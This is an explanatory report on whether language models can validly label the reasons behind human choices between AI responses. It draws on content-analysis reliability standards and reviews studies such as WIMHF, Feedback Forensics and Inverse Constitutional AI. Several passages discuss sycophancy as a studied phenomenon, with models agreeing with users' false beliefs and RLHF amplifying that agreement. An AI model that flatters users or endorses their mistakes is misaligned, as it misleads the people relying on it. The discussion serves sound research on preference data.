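# Validity of language models as coders of the reasons behind human preferences between AI outputs

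## What it means for a model to explain a human choice

Companies that build language models routinely ask people to compare two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. The records of these choices, called preference data, help train new models and rank existing ones. Each record contains only the choice, so researchers who want to know what people liked have begun to give each pair of responses to another language model, which labels how the two differ, such as which is more polite, more accurate or more flattering to the user. A statistical model then relates the labels to the choices. Social scientists have long used trained human readers for this kind of labelling, in a method called content analysis, and have developed standards that readers must meet before their labels should be trusted. Whether a language model meets those standards is a separate question from whether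 its labels predict choices well.

### Preference data and reward models

An entry in a preference dataset usually consists of a prompt, two responses and a mark for the one a person preferred. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, includes an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on the responses of many models. A user asked who the South African president was. One model replied only "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and suggested checking recent sources. The person preferred the Ramaphosa answer. Its correctness is a plausible reason, but it was also longer, more cautious and in full sentences, and the entry would look the same if one of those differences had decided the choice.

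Developers collect such comparisons because people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. They use them to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a number. Training adjusts the reward model until the responses people chose tend to score higher than the ones they rejected. The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, connects scores to choices like this:

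P(A chosen over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two responses. If the scores are equal, each response has a 50% chance of being preferred. The higher-scoring response has about a 73% chance if it is ahead by 1, and about 88% if it is ahead by 2. The developer then trains a language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly, usually with a penalty for moving far from its starting behaviour.

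Only the difference between the scores enters the formula, so choices carry no information about a quality that both responses have equally. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) give the example of secular and traditional values. If the two responses in every pair are both secular or both traditional, the dataset cannot show which outlook people prefer, however many choices it contains.

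A reward model can predict human choices well without explaining them. In the simplest design that Liu and colleagues describe, the score is a weighted sum of the entries in the language model's internal representation of the prompt and response. For a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters, that representation has 4,096 entries, none of which has a name like "polite" or "accurate". Attribute labels are supposed to provide the missing explanation.

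The choices themselves are also less reliable than they look on record. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes preference data as judgments that people make under instructions, in a cultural context, often under time pressure, and warns that a person may reward confidence in a wrong answer. People also do not always repeat their choices. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier answers, and favoured the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The sample is small, but if about a third of choices fail to repeat, no list of attributes could account for all of them.

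The meaning of a choice also depends on the instructions people were given. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026) compares three widely used datasets. For HH-RLHF, Anthropic asked crowdworkers to pick the more helpful response as if they had written the request themselves. Chatbot Arena collects votes from visitors to a public website, who compare answers to their own questions. Community Alignment, built to study diverse values, recruited annotators in five countries and had them choose among four responses instead of two. Researchers can split a four-way choice into pairs and analyse it alongside the others, but people in different datasets may still have been answering different questions.

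### What content analysts do

Content analysis turns texts into data. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) follows the methodologist Klaus Krippendorff in defining the method's goal as making "replicable and valid inferences from texts" to the contexts in which people use them. The researcher first chooses the unit to be labeled, which may be a speech, a news story or, for preference data, a response pair. The researcher then writes a codebook, which defines each category and gives rules for applying it. Coders read the units and assign the labels.

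In a modest study described in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* (Hayes and Krippendorff, 2007), five coders read 40 newspaper articles about a political race and rated whether the tone of each made the challenger look like a sure loser, somewhat competitive, competitive or a likely winner. They trained beforehand and then judged the articles independently. Independence is a strict requirement. Krippendorff explains in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, a guide for users of a text-coding program, that coders should rely only on identical written instructions. Coders who are friends, or who discuss the hard cases, will agree more often for reasons unrelated to the codebook, so another team using the same codebook could not expect to get the same data.

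The result should be both reliable and valid. Reliability is the extent to which different coders, working separately from the same codebook, give the same units the same labels. Content analysts measure it with agreement coefficients, which correct for matches expected by chance. Validity is the extent to which the labels measure what they are supposed to measure. Lombard, Snyder-Duch and Bracken (2002) write in *Content Analysis in Mass Communication* that reliability is necessary for validity but does not ensure it.

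It is easy to build a measure that is reliable but not valid. Suppose a codebook defines politeness as the number of times a response contains "please" or "thank you". Any two coders, or a simple computer program, will agree perfectly, but they will also rate "please read the question before wasting my time" as polite. Nakamura and colleagues describe this as a tension that no codebook fully avoids. Mechanical rules are easy to replicate but tend to miss the concept, while coders with more room for judgment can capture the concept better but will agree less with each other.

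The tension is sharper for some attributes than for others. Content analysts distinguish manifest content, which is on the surface of a text, from latent content, which a coder has to interpret. Length in words is manifest, while flattery is latent because the same compliment may be fair praise for one poem and flattery for another. Most of the attributes that interest people who study preference data are latent. For these, Krippendorff, like Nakamura and colleagues, holds that texts have no qualities independent of their readers. On this view, two careful coders can disagree without either having made a mistake.

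### From one choice to a weight

In an invented example, a woman tells an AI assistant that she thinks her cactus needs water every day and asks how much to give it. Response A calls daily care a lovely habit and recommends a quarter of a cup each morning. Response B warns that daily watering will probably rot the roots and advises her to water only when the soil is completely dry. She chooses A.

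Now a language model acts as the coder. Its prompt contains the pair and a codebook with three attributes: agreement with the user's belief, warmth and factual accuracy. For each attribute, the model returns +1 if A has more of it, −1 if B has more, and 0 if neither does. Sharma, Tong and colleagues used labels on this scale in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), as did Movva and colleagues in part of their work. For the cactus pair, the labels are +1 for agreement, +1 for warmth and −1 for accuracy.

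The researcher repeats this for thousands of pairs and fits a logistic regression, which finds the attribute weights that best predict the choices:

P(A chosen) = σ(w₁ × agreement + w₂ × warmth + w₃ × accuracy)

This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, with a weighted sum of named labels in place of the difference between two scores. Suppose the weights are 0.4 for agreement, 0.2 for warmth and 0.5 for accuracy. If two responses differ only in agreement, the regression gives the more agreeable one a 60% chance of being chosen. For the cactus pair, the sum is 0.4 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.1, so response A's chance is about 52%.

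So the regression shows a clear tendency to favour agreement but explains almost nothing about this particular choice. That isn't a defect, because the weights summarise thousands of choices by many people, and the cactus owner made only one of them.

### Four claims in one sentence

The explanation "she chose A because it agreed with her", when based on a positive weight on agreement and a label of +1, combines four claims that are useful to name separately.

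- Presence: response A agrees with her belief more than response B does.
- Prediction: across the dataset, people choose the more agreeable response more often, once the other labels are taken into account.
- Influence: if A had agreed with her less and stayed the same in every other respect, she would have been less likely to choose it.
- Reason: she took A's agreement with her as a point in its favour, and chose it on that ground.

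The presence claim is about the text alone, not her choice. It requires the evidence that content analysts ask for: independent coders who reach the same label using the same codebook, and reasons to think that the label identifies agreement in the text rather than, say, a cheerful tone.

Showing that an attribute predicts choices requires labels and choices for many pairs, and preferably a test on pairs not used in the regression. It also requires controls. Movva and colleagues hold the difference in word count constant because people in many datasets favour longer responses, and the weight on an attribute that tends to come with length would otherwise reflect that preference. Even a sound weight describes a population and can be wrong for many of the people in it. In Community Alignment, they found a strong overall preference for bulleted lists over paragraphs, but estimated that 18% of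 annotators preferred the opposite.

A weight can also be real and still mislead about influence. In Community Alignment again, an emphasis on environmental sustainability went with a predicted win rate 34 points lower. When Movva and colleagues read the pairs, the likelier explanation seemed to be that sustainability had little to do with what the prompts asked, so people were rejecting irrelevant advice, whatever its topic. Hostility to environmentalism seemed less likely, since three quarters of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. To establish influence, a researcher has to change the attribute, keep the rest of the response the same and see whether choices change. Even then the result is an average, because nobody can observe the cactus owner making the same choice for the first time twice. People also often fail to repeat their choices, so a single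 reversal would prove little.

The reason claim is about the person's own view of the matter. Philosophers speak here of a motivating reason, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* describes, roughly, as a reason that the person acting takes to favour the action and that guides her in acting. Something can influence a choice without meeting that description. The warm tone of response A may have swayed the cactus owner although she never counted warmth as a merit. Evidence for the reason claim therefore has to bear on what she had in mind, and a coder who sees only two texts is badly placed to supply it. *Achieving Reliability*, a textbook chapter on coding, makes a similar point about lying: whether a speaker is lying deliberately may be something only the speaker can judge. (Asking her is the obvious remedy, though people can be wrong about their own reasons.)

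The four claims do not build on one another in sequence. Suppose the cactus owner chose A because she believed it was accurate, although B is more accurate. Accuracy was her reason, but the coder correctly gives the accuracy label to B. The regression then counts her choice as evidence against a preference for accuracy, which is the reverse of the truth. Better coding would not remove this error, because the labels are already correct.

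Some purposes don't require all four claims. A developer who wants to forecast what a reward model will learn from a dataset often needs to establish only prediction, since, as Movva and colleagues note, a model can learn from an attribute that merely correlates with the choices. Someone who wants to say what people value must establish more than that.

### Why errors matter

Researchers already use explanations of this kind to assign blame. Sharma and colleagues relied partly on model-made labels when they traced sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to tell users what they want to hear, in part to the human choices used in training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later coded three datasets with a scheme that also recorded whether the user's claim was valid, and concluded that their results weaken the broad version of that claim about sycophancy. Changing the codebook can therefore change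 how much researchers blame the people who made the choices.

Misreading human choices matters more because training can enlarge a small bias in them. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove that a model lightly trained against a reward model agrees more with users' false beliefs if responses that agree with those beliefs earn a higher average reward than responses that correct them. They trace such a reward gap to bias in the human choices, and describe the earlier evidence on how this happens as mostly observational. A developer who misreads the reasons for those choices may look for the bias in the wrong place.

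Other uses alter the data directly. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend auditing preference datasets by the type and validity of the user's claim and reweighting them before training. Movva and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena voters tended to reject refusals, often in favour of unsafe answers, so they swapped the chosen and rejected responses in up to 1,000 pairs where this pattern was strongest. A reward model trained on the altered data scored 46.2% on a safety test, up from 8.9% (guessing would score 25%), and its other abilities held steady. This gain depended on identifying the right pairs. Swapping a wrongly identified pair would train the reward model on the opposite of a person's sound judgment.

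## How models label response pairs, and what the studies checked

Researchers have used language models as coders in two main ways. Some choose the attributes beforehand and ask the model only to apply them to response pairs. Others use software to find differences between responses in a dataset, then ask a model to name those differences. The model may mislabel a pair in the first design and misname a real difference in the second, so a check designed to catch one kind of error can miss the other.

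### Attributes fixed in advance

In an early study, *DecipherPref*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2023) analyzed 5,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts from a dataset released by OpenAI. Human evaluators had marked the better summary in each pair. The researchers listed 37 factors that might explain these choices. A program could measure some of them, such as length. For the others, the researchers used GPT-4, which read one summary at a time and answered yes-or-no questions about it, or split it into single facts and compared each fact with the original post.

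Hu and colleagues then compared the factors by counting wins. When people preferred one summary, every factor found only in that summary got a win over every factor found only in the other. Suppose people preferred a clear, long summary to a short one with two invented facts. Clarity and length would each get a win over shortness and over invention, even if the invented facts alone decided the preference. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that this way of counting rests on a strong assumption.

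The four highest-ranked factors were whether a summary served the same purpose as the post, was unambiguous, matched the post's style and was fluent. Having many invented facts ranked last. The researchers checked 50 summaries by hand and found that GPT-4 had split 43 of them into facts correctly. They also put its accuracy at 89% for detecting invented facts and 83% for judging whether a fact belonged to the main point of the post. These checks did not cover any of the top four factors, which GPT-4 judged by itself with a yes or no.

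In *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) moved from summaries to real conversations with chatbots and compared people's preferences with those of 32 language models. Sharma and colleagues had already used fixed attributes to study sycophancy.

The researchers asked Claude 2, a model made by Anthropic, to suggest attributes, then merged those that meant much the same thing and kept 24. (The paper's main text gives 23, and its results combine two questions about agreement with the user.) GPT-4 then labelled 15,000 random pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. Each prompt contained the conversation, the two responses and a question about one attribute. The researchers also told GPT-4 to consider that the responses might be equal on that attribute, and to explain its answer in one sentence. That comes to 360,000 labels, far more than a team of trained readers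 could easily produce.

GPT-4's only coding instructions were the questions themselves. For politeness, it had to identify which response "is more polite". Ten of the 24 questions added a sentence of definition, for example that truthful responses are "objectively correct". None included worked examples or rules for doubtful cases, such as whether a courteous reply that ignores the request counts as polite. For the questions on agreement, GPT-4 had to identify which response fit better with the user's "preferences, biases, and beliefs", so a response could earn the label either by repeating a user's mistake or by respecting a request for vegetarian recipes. This distinction matters for Bhattacharjee and colleagues' later recoding.

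The prompt did not tell GPT-4 which response the human chose, but GPT-4 could still form its own opinion of which was better. Some of the questions, such as which response is better written or more relevant, invite that opinion.

### From labels to weights

Sharma and colleagues related the labels to the choices with a Bayesian logistic regression:

P(A chosen over B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + αₙφₙ), with each αᵢ ~ Laplace(0, 0.01)

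Each φ is an attribute label and each α an attribute weight, as in the cactus example. The model adds a Bayesian prior, which is the researcher's assumption, made before seeing the data, about which weights are plausible. The analysis then updates this assumption using the data. The prior here is a Laplace distribution, which is symmetric with a sharp peak at zero. It treats each attribute as equally likely to attract or repel people, and as unlikely to do much of either. A weight of 0.01, which is typical under this prior, would raise a response's chance of being chosen from 50% to 50.25%. Moving a weight far from zero takes consistent evidence from many pairs, so the estimates tend to understate the attributes' effects.

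On 1,000 pairs set aside for testing, the regression predicted the choice correctly 71.3% of the time. A reward model with 52 billion parameters, trained on the same dataset, was correct about 72% of the time. The difference is within the margin of error, which is nearly 3 points either way for a sample of 1,000. The strongest single attribute changed a response's chance of winning by only about 6 points, which corresponds to a weight of roughly 0.24. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors, though being authoritative was a stronger predictor in some versions of the analysis. Truthfulness also raised a response's chances.

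There is much less evidence that the labels were correct. Sharma and colleagues report that they checked labels by hand and found that GPT-4 did the task well, but they don't report how many labels they read or how often they disagreed with one. They also repeated the analysis with Claude 2 as the coder and describe the results as qualitatively similar. This makes it less likely that the findings depend on a quirk of GPT-4, but both models could make the same mistakes, and two coders can produce similar overall results even when they often differ on individual pairs.

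The researchers also checked the regression by refitting it six times, leaving out a different sixth of the data each time, and then refitting it with individual attributes removed. The main trends held. But all of these versions used the same GPT-4 labels, so a systematic labelling error would have affected every one. The researchers also argued that labelling errors should not matter much in such a large dataset, but more data reduces the random error in an estimate without reducing its bias.

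### Principles proposed from the choices

A fixed list cannot reveal an attribute that nobody thought to include. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, tried to get the list from the data instead. In constitutional AI, a developer writes a set of principles, called a constitution, and a model judges responses by them. The inverse problem is to find a short list of principles that would let a model reproduce judgments people have already made.

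A model receives pairs of responses with the human choice for each, and generates principles that could explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". Software groups principles that mean nearly the same thing and keeps one from each group. A model then goes through the pairs again and labels which response each principle favours, or marks the principle as irrelevant. According to the paper, the model does not have the human choice during this voting step. The software compares the votes with the human choices, drops principles that rarely apply or that produce more incorrect votes than correct ones, and ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect ones.

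The choices determine which principles are proposed and which are kept, but the model votes on each pair without seeing which response was chosen. When Findeis and colleagues removed the testing and filtering steps, performance fell on every dataset they tried. On data where they had reversed the choices, the untested principles did no better than guessing. A model that knows which response won can produce plausible explanations, but their plausibility was a poor guide to whether they held for other pairs.

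To validate the method, the researchers gave a model the finished list and measured how many of the original choices it reproduced. In one test with a known answer, they wrote 30 pairs according to three arbitrary rules (prefer cats to dogs, green to blue, and lemon ice cream to raspberry), and the method often recovered principles close to those rules.

Real preferences were harder to learn from. On AlpacaEval, a set of 648 pairs judged by four people each, GPT-4o agreed well with the human majority when told only to pick the better response, and adding principles brought no improvement. When the researchers reversed all the choices, the principles raised agreement with the reversed choices from 34% to 61%, which shows that the method can find preferences opposed to the model's own. For ordinary data, though, a successful reconstruction is weak evidence for the principles, because the model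 could have reproduced most of the choices without them. Findeis and colleagues discuss this limitation. They also stress that several lists of principles may fit the same choices, and that there is no evidence that the original annotators used any of them.

Some of the applications were also very small. The researchers produced three principles for each of two Chatbot Arena users, who had made 9 and 12 choices, and tested the principles on those same choices. The resulting fit describes a few past choices but provides no evidence that the principles would predict later ones.

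The same wording did not always work for another coder. GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance with the list that GPT-4o had written for the reversed data. Anthropic's Claude models did better with such a list, though with some loss of performance.

The votes can also be odd in ways that reconstruction doesn't reveal. One principle was to select the response that "is overly lengthy and lacks brevity". GPT-4o-mini treated it as relevant to 97.1% of Chatbot Arena pairs, and its votes matched the human choice in 57.1% of those. It seems unlikely that nearly every pair contained an overly long response. The model was probably picking the longer one, in which case the result shows a preference for length rather than excessive length. Having people code a few dozen pairs would probably have shown whether this was happening.

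### A toolkit with a human comparison

In *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) built a public toolkit on this work and added such a comparison. They knew of no earlier study that had tested whether models can label traits of this kind. The toolkit can discover new traits with the earlier method, in which the model that proposes them is again given the human choice. Most of the published experiments instead use a fixed list of 40 traits, so their design is closer to that of the sycophancy study. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, labels which response in a pair shows each trait more, or whether both or neither do. It does this without using the human choice, which the software uses only afterward, to compare with the model's labels.

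Instead of fitting a regression, the toolkit calculates a number called strength for each trait:

strength = κ × relevance, where κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Relevance is the share of pairs in which the model picks one response over the other. Suppose the model picks a response in 60% of pairs, and its pick matches the human choice in 65% of those. With chance agreement at 50%, κ is 0.30 and the strength is 0.18 (0.60 × 0.30). On 10,000 pairs from Chatbot Arena, structured formatting had the highest strength at 0.17, followed by verbosity at 0.16 and factual correctness at 0.11. Conciseness had a strength of −0.09.

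κ is Cohen's kappa, which content analysts normally use to measure agreement between two coders. Here it measures how closely a trait is associated with a response being chosen, so a high value is not evidence that the labels are reliable. Strength is also calculated for each trait separately. If long answers tend to have headings and lists, a preference for either length or formatting will raise the strength of both, whereas a regression that includes both would try to separate their effects.

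For the human comparison, two of the authors labelled 101 Chatbot Arena pairs on ten traits without seeing the model's answers. They first decided whether each trait was relevant to the pair and, if so, which response showed it more. They agreed on relevance 82% of the time, with an average kappa of only 0.34, and on which response showed the trait more 88% of the time, with an average kappa of 0.60. Kappa can be low even when agreement is high. For politeness, they agreed on relevance in 78% of pairs, but both chose the same one of the two answers so often that chance alone would have produced about 76% agreement, which leaves a kappa of 0.09.

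The model agreed with the combined human labels in 80% of cases on whether a trait was relevant and in 88% on which response had more of it, before any correction for chance. The 88% is also somewhat inflated, because the two authors counted a trait as irrelevant when they had picked opposite responses, which excluded the most disputed cases from that comparison. They also used the same 101 pairs to select the coder and to validate it.

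The model picked the same response as the humans 88% of the time on average, but only 64% of the time on factual correctness, where guessing would give 50%. The 64% comes from a small number of pairs, so the true rate could easily be quite different. Even so, it is a poor basis for concluding that Arena voters reward correct answers, although factual correctness is the third-strongest trait in the Chatbot Arena results. Asking the model several times and accepting only unanimous answers raised agreement on factual correctness to 78%, but Findeis and colleagues decided that the overall improvement did not justify three times the cost.

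Findeis and colleagues also tested a different coder by having Claude Haiku 4.5 relabel comparisons in which ten models had answered the same prompts as GPT-4o. For most traits, the ten models came out in a similar order. On casual language, however, GPT-5.1-Chat had a strength of 0.03 relative to GPT-4o with Gemini as the coder and 0.63 with Claude. Two coders can give "similar results" overall and still differ greatly on one attribute, which is a reason to report such comparisons attribute by attribute. Findeis and colleagues recommend confirming differences on a single trait with a model from another developer.

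### Features found without the choices

Movva and colleagues use the human choices only in the last step of their method, WIMHF, which is named after the initials of their paper's title. They applied it to seven datasets after removing questions with objectively correct answers, such as those in mathematics and coding.

The method starts with an embedding model, which turns each response into a list of 1,536 numbers that represent its content. Subtracting one list from the other gives a numerical description of how the two responses differ. The researchers then train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that learns to summarise such lists with a few active features and to rebuild the originals from the summary. Theirs has 32 features for each dataset, of which about four are active in a typical pair. The features are unnamed at this stage, but a positive value means response A has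 more of the feature and a negative value means response B does.

The embeddings cover only the responses, because adding the prompt did not consistently improve predictions. Movva and colleagues suggest that responses often reveal the important details of a request anyway. Still, omitting the prompt limits the method for some attributes. For example, whether response A agrees with the cactus owner depends on what she said about watering, so the method can detect agreement only as far as the responses reveal her view.

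To name a feature, GPT-5 receives five pairs in which the feature is especially strong, without the human choices, and describes the difference in a short phrase such as "uses emojis". The researchers repeat this with other examples until they have five candidate descriptions. A smaller model, GPT-5-mini, then acts as coder and labels 300 new pairs +1, −1 or 0 for each candidate. Fidelity is the correlation between these labels and the feature's actual values. The candidate with the highest fidelity becomes the feature's name if the correlation is statistically significant.

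Only then do the choices come in, through a separate regression for each feature:

P(A chosen) = σ(α + β × feature value + γ × difference in word count)

The regression uses the autoencoder's value rather than GPT-5-mini's label, so mislabelling a pair does not change the weight β. If the description is wrong, however, the weight is sound but applies to something other than what the description says. The exception is a comparison across five datasets, where the regression used GPT-5-mini's labels for 10,000 pairs from each dataset on 12 attributes. Labelling errors could therefore affect the weights, as in the sycophancy study, which also used labels in the regression.

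### What the fidelity filter lets through

A great deal therefore depends on the fidelity check, and the bar is low. It asks whether the correlation is distinguishable from zero. Movva and colleagues require a significance level of 0.05 after a Bonferroni correction, which divides the level by the number of tests. With 32 features, each one has to reach 0.05 / 32 ≈ 0.0016. The smallest correlation that passes with n = 300 pairs follows from the usual test:

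r = t / √(t² + n − 2) ≈ 3.19 / √(3.19² + 298) ≈ 0.18

A correlation of 0.18 means the labels account for about 3% of the variation in the feature (0.18² ≈ 0.03). With more pairs, even weaker correlations would pass. Choosing the best of five descriptions by the same score also makes passing slightly easier, since five attempts are more likely than one to produce a passing result by chance.

The paper lists the features that passed as "high-fidelity" but does not give their fidelity values. Many descriptions may have far exceeded the minimum, but a reader cannot tell which ones fit closely and which barely passed. The number of features that passed ranges from 16 of 32 for PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, to 31 of 32 for Community Alignment. Across all seven datasets, 160 of 224 passed, so more than a quarter failed even this test.

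Fidelity would not be a reliability coefficient even if the values were available. Movva and colleagues point out that it depends on how interpretable the feature is, how good the description is and how reliably the coder applies it, so a low value could come from any of the three. To measure reliability separately, at least two coders would have to apply the same description to the same pairs. The researchers advise treating descriptions as a starting point and reading examples before drawing conclusions.

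### The other evidence for WIMHF

Among several further validations, the paper reports how well the features predict choices. On average, they achieve 67% of a reward model's improvement over chance, ranging from 93% on Chatbot Arena to 30% on HH-RLHF. These predictions use the feature values, not the descriptions, so they would be just as accurate if every description were wrong. They show that the autoencoder found differences that matter to people, but not whether GPT-5 described those differences correctly.

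The low figure for HH-RLHF is surprising because, in the sycophancy study, 24 labels predicted choices from the same source about as well as a reward model. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because they use different subsets and measures of accuracy. But GPT-4 had also read the user's request and judged which response was better written and more relevant, while WIMHF did neither. Some of the predictive power in the earlier study may therefore have come from GPT-4's own view of which response was better.

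Movva and colleagues also compared how well attributes from WIMHF and the older Inverse Constitutional AI predict choices, using the top ten from each method on each of five datasets. Of WIMHF's 50 attributes, 43 had a statistically significant relationship with the choices, against 28 for Inverse Constitutional AI. WIMHF also found specific preferences that Inverse Constitutional AI missed, including Arena voters favoring unsafe answers.

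Another test used short explanations that Community Alignment annotators had written for some of their choices. WIMHF never used these explanations. For 5,000 pairs, GPT-5 judged whether the explanation mentioned any of the pair's four active features. It found a match in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for four inactive features picked at random. The 27-point difference is evidence that the descriptions relate to what people noticed. The 60.4% alone is weaker evidence, because a third of explanations matched features that weren't active in the pair. The instructions told GPT-5 to ignore direction, so an explanation from an annotator who liked a discussion of AI would match the feature "does not discuss AI". A match therefore shows that the annotator and the description were on the same topic, but not that they agreed about which response had more of the attribute or whether that was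 good.

In what Movva and colleagues call a basic "sniff test", three machine learning researchers who did not write the paper rated 47 of the features that best predicted choices. By the median rating, all 47 were interpretable, meaning that the rater could easily decide whether a response fitted the description, and 41 were helpful for understanding what people prefer. But the researchers only rated the descriptions and did not use them to label any pairs. People often find a category clear but then apply it differently from their colleagues.

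The relabelling experiment is better evidence for one description, "refuses user's request". If that feature had been tracking something else, swapping the choices where it was strongest would probably not have improved the reward model's safety score so much. The swap also changed the Chatbot Arena rankings, moving 16 of 30 models by at least 50 Elo points and raising Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 112. The experiment supports the description where the feature is strongest, which is also where a coder would find the cases easiest. It did not test the weaker cases or the other 159 descriptions that passed the filter.

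The table compares the human checks in the five studies.

| Study | Model coder | Attributes | Human check | Reliability coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | GPT-4 | 37 fixed factors, some counted by a program | 50 summaries; 83–89% accuracy on three tasks, none covering the top four factors | None reported |
| Sharma and colleagues | GPT-4, repeated with Claude 2 | 24 fixed | Manual inspection, no figures | None reported |
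| Findeis and colleagues (Inverse Constitutional AI) | Mainly GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o | Proposed by a model that has the choices | None reported for the votes | None reported |
| Findeis and colleagues (Feedback Forensics) | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40 fixed, with an option to discover more | Two authors, 101 pairs, ten traits; model matched them on 88% (which response) and 80% (relevance) | Between the two authors only: mean kappa 0.60 (which response) and 0.34 (relevance) |
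| Movva and colleagues | GPT-5-mini | 32 discovered per dataset, 16 to 31 kept | Three researchers rated 47 descriptions but labelled no pairs | None reported |

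## How content analysts test whether coders agree

Only one of the five studies compared above reported a reliability coefficient, and only for its human coders. Content analysts would normally want a coefficient for every attribute before using any of the labels. They mostly agree on how to run a reliability test, but they disagree more about how to calculate the coefficient, especially for attributes on which few response pairs differ.

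### From codebook to reliability sample

Lombard and colleagues drew up guidelines for this routine after a survey showed how often researchers skipped parts of it. Of 200 content analyses published between 1994 and 1998, only 69% reported on reliability. Of those, 41% gave the result for at least one specific variable, 14% stated how much training the coders received, and 26% explained what happened to the disagreements.

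Under the guidelines, the coders first try a draft codebook on a few texts, ideally ones that will not be in the study. They compare notes, and the researcher rewrites whatever confused them. The coders then do a pilot test, labeling about 30 randomly chosen units without consulting anyone. If they agree too little, the researcher trains them further or revises the codebook again, and replaces a coder only in extreme cases. After a successful pilot, the coders independently label a random sample of the full material, and the published agreement figures come from this sample. It should contain at least 50 units or 10% of the material, though it rarely needs more than 300 units.

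Each variable needs its own agreement coefficient, because an average can be acceptable even when agreement on one variable is too low. In preference research, every attribute is a variable, so a study with 24 attributes needs 24 coefficients.

Some disagreements will remain, and the researcher has to decide which label goes into the final data. Lombard and colleagues accept picking one coder's label at random, taking the majority label, asking an expert or having the coders talk it through. But the researcher has to calculate the coefficient from the labels coders gave before any such discussion, for the same reason that Krippendorff wants coders to work apart. Discussion during training does no harm if its results go into the codebook.

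The OPPO AI Agent Team followed much of this cycle to classify the failures of AI systems that write research reports (*How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?*, 2025). The team used five models from different families to generate categories of failure. Three experts then independently labelled a random sample of 24 records, and the team calculated Krippendorff's alpha. The experts spent about five hours discussing their disagreements and refining the definitions, then repeated the exercise twice more, with 54 records each time. The later rounds matter most because the experts changed the definitions after the first.

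### Percent agreement, kappa and alpha

Suppose two coders read 100 response pairs and decide for each whether the responses differ in flattery.

| | Coder 2: yes | Coder 2: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder 1: yes | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Coder 1: no | 6 | 84 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of units on which the coders give the same label:

Aₒ = (4 + 84) / 100 = 0.88

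Each coder answers no for 90% of the pairs, so most of that 88% agreement comes from pairs where both said no. If they had assigned labels at random in the same proportions, both would have said no to 81% of the pairs (0.9 × 0.9) and yes to 1% (0.1 × 0.1), so they would have agreed on 82%.

Cohen's kappa, introduced earlier, corrects for this expected agreement, Aₑ:

κ = (Aₒ − Aₑ) / (1 − Aₑ) = (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.33

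Chance left 18 percentage points for the coders to gain, and they gained 6 of them.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead. It compares the disagreement observed, Dₒ, with the disagreement expected if the labels had nothing to do with the texts, Dₑ. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, gives a short form for two coders and two labels:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ = 1 − (n − 1) × d / (n₁ × n₀) = 1 − (199 × 12) / (20 × 180) ≈ 0.34

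Here n is the total number of labels (200, because two coders each labelled 100 pairs), d is the number of pairs on which the coders disagree, and n₁ and n₀ are the total numbers of yes and no labels from both coders.

The two results are close, but the formulas define chance differently. Kappa uses how often each coder chose each label, while alpha pools the labels as if the coders were interchangeable. Suppose all 12 lone yeses had come from coder 1, so that coder 1 said yes 16 times and coder 2 only 4 times. Alpha would still be 0.34, since the pool contains the same 20 yeses, but kappa would rise to 0.36 because the coders now differ consistently in how they read the codebook. Hayes and Krippendorff consider this a reason not to use kappa for reliability.

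Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, defend kappa for a different purpose. They imagine an investor with two advisers, an optimist who usually says "buy" and a pessimist who usually says "sell". The two agree less often than like-minded advisers would, but when they do agree, the investor has more reason to trust them. Kappa scores their agreement somewhat higher for this reason. They also recommend alpha, or a coefficient that pools the coders' labels in the same way, for testing whether new coders could reproduce the labels, but add that the difference is usually small in practice.

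Alpha also works with any number of coders, allows for missing labels and can count some disagreements as worse than others. In Hayes and Krippendorff's newspaper study, the five coders made only 159 of the 200 possible judgments, and most of their disagreements were between neighbouring points on the four-point scale. Alpha was 0.76 when the calculation took the order of the points into account, and 0.48 when it counted every mismatch equally.

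If a researcher treats the attribute labels +1, 0 and −1 as points on a numerical scale, alpha squares the distances between them, so a disagreement between +1 and −1 counts four times as much as one between +1 and 0. That seems reasonable for flattery, since a coder who finds the wrong response more flattering has made a worse mistake than one who sees no difference. But the choice of scale can change alpha a lot, so the researcher should make it in advance and report it.

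### Where the thresholds come from

Content analysts usually ask for an alpha of at least 0.80, and accept values between 0.667 and 0.80 for tentative conclusions only. The flattery labels fall well below 0.667. *Reliability Measurement without Limits* (Reidsma and Carletta, 2008) traces the 0.80 threshold to a remark in Krippendorff's 1980 textbook that content analysts tended not to find statistically significant correlations between two hand-coded variables when the variables' reliability was below 0.80. That observation is useful for one kind of analysis, but it doesn't show that 0.80 is enough for others.

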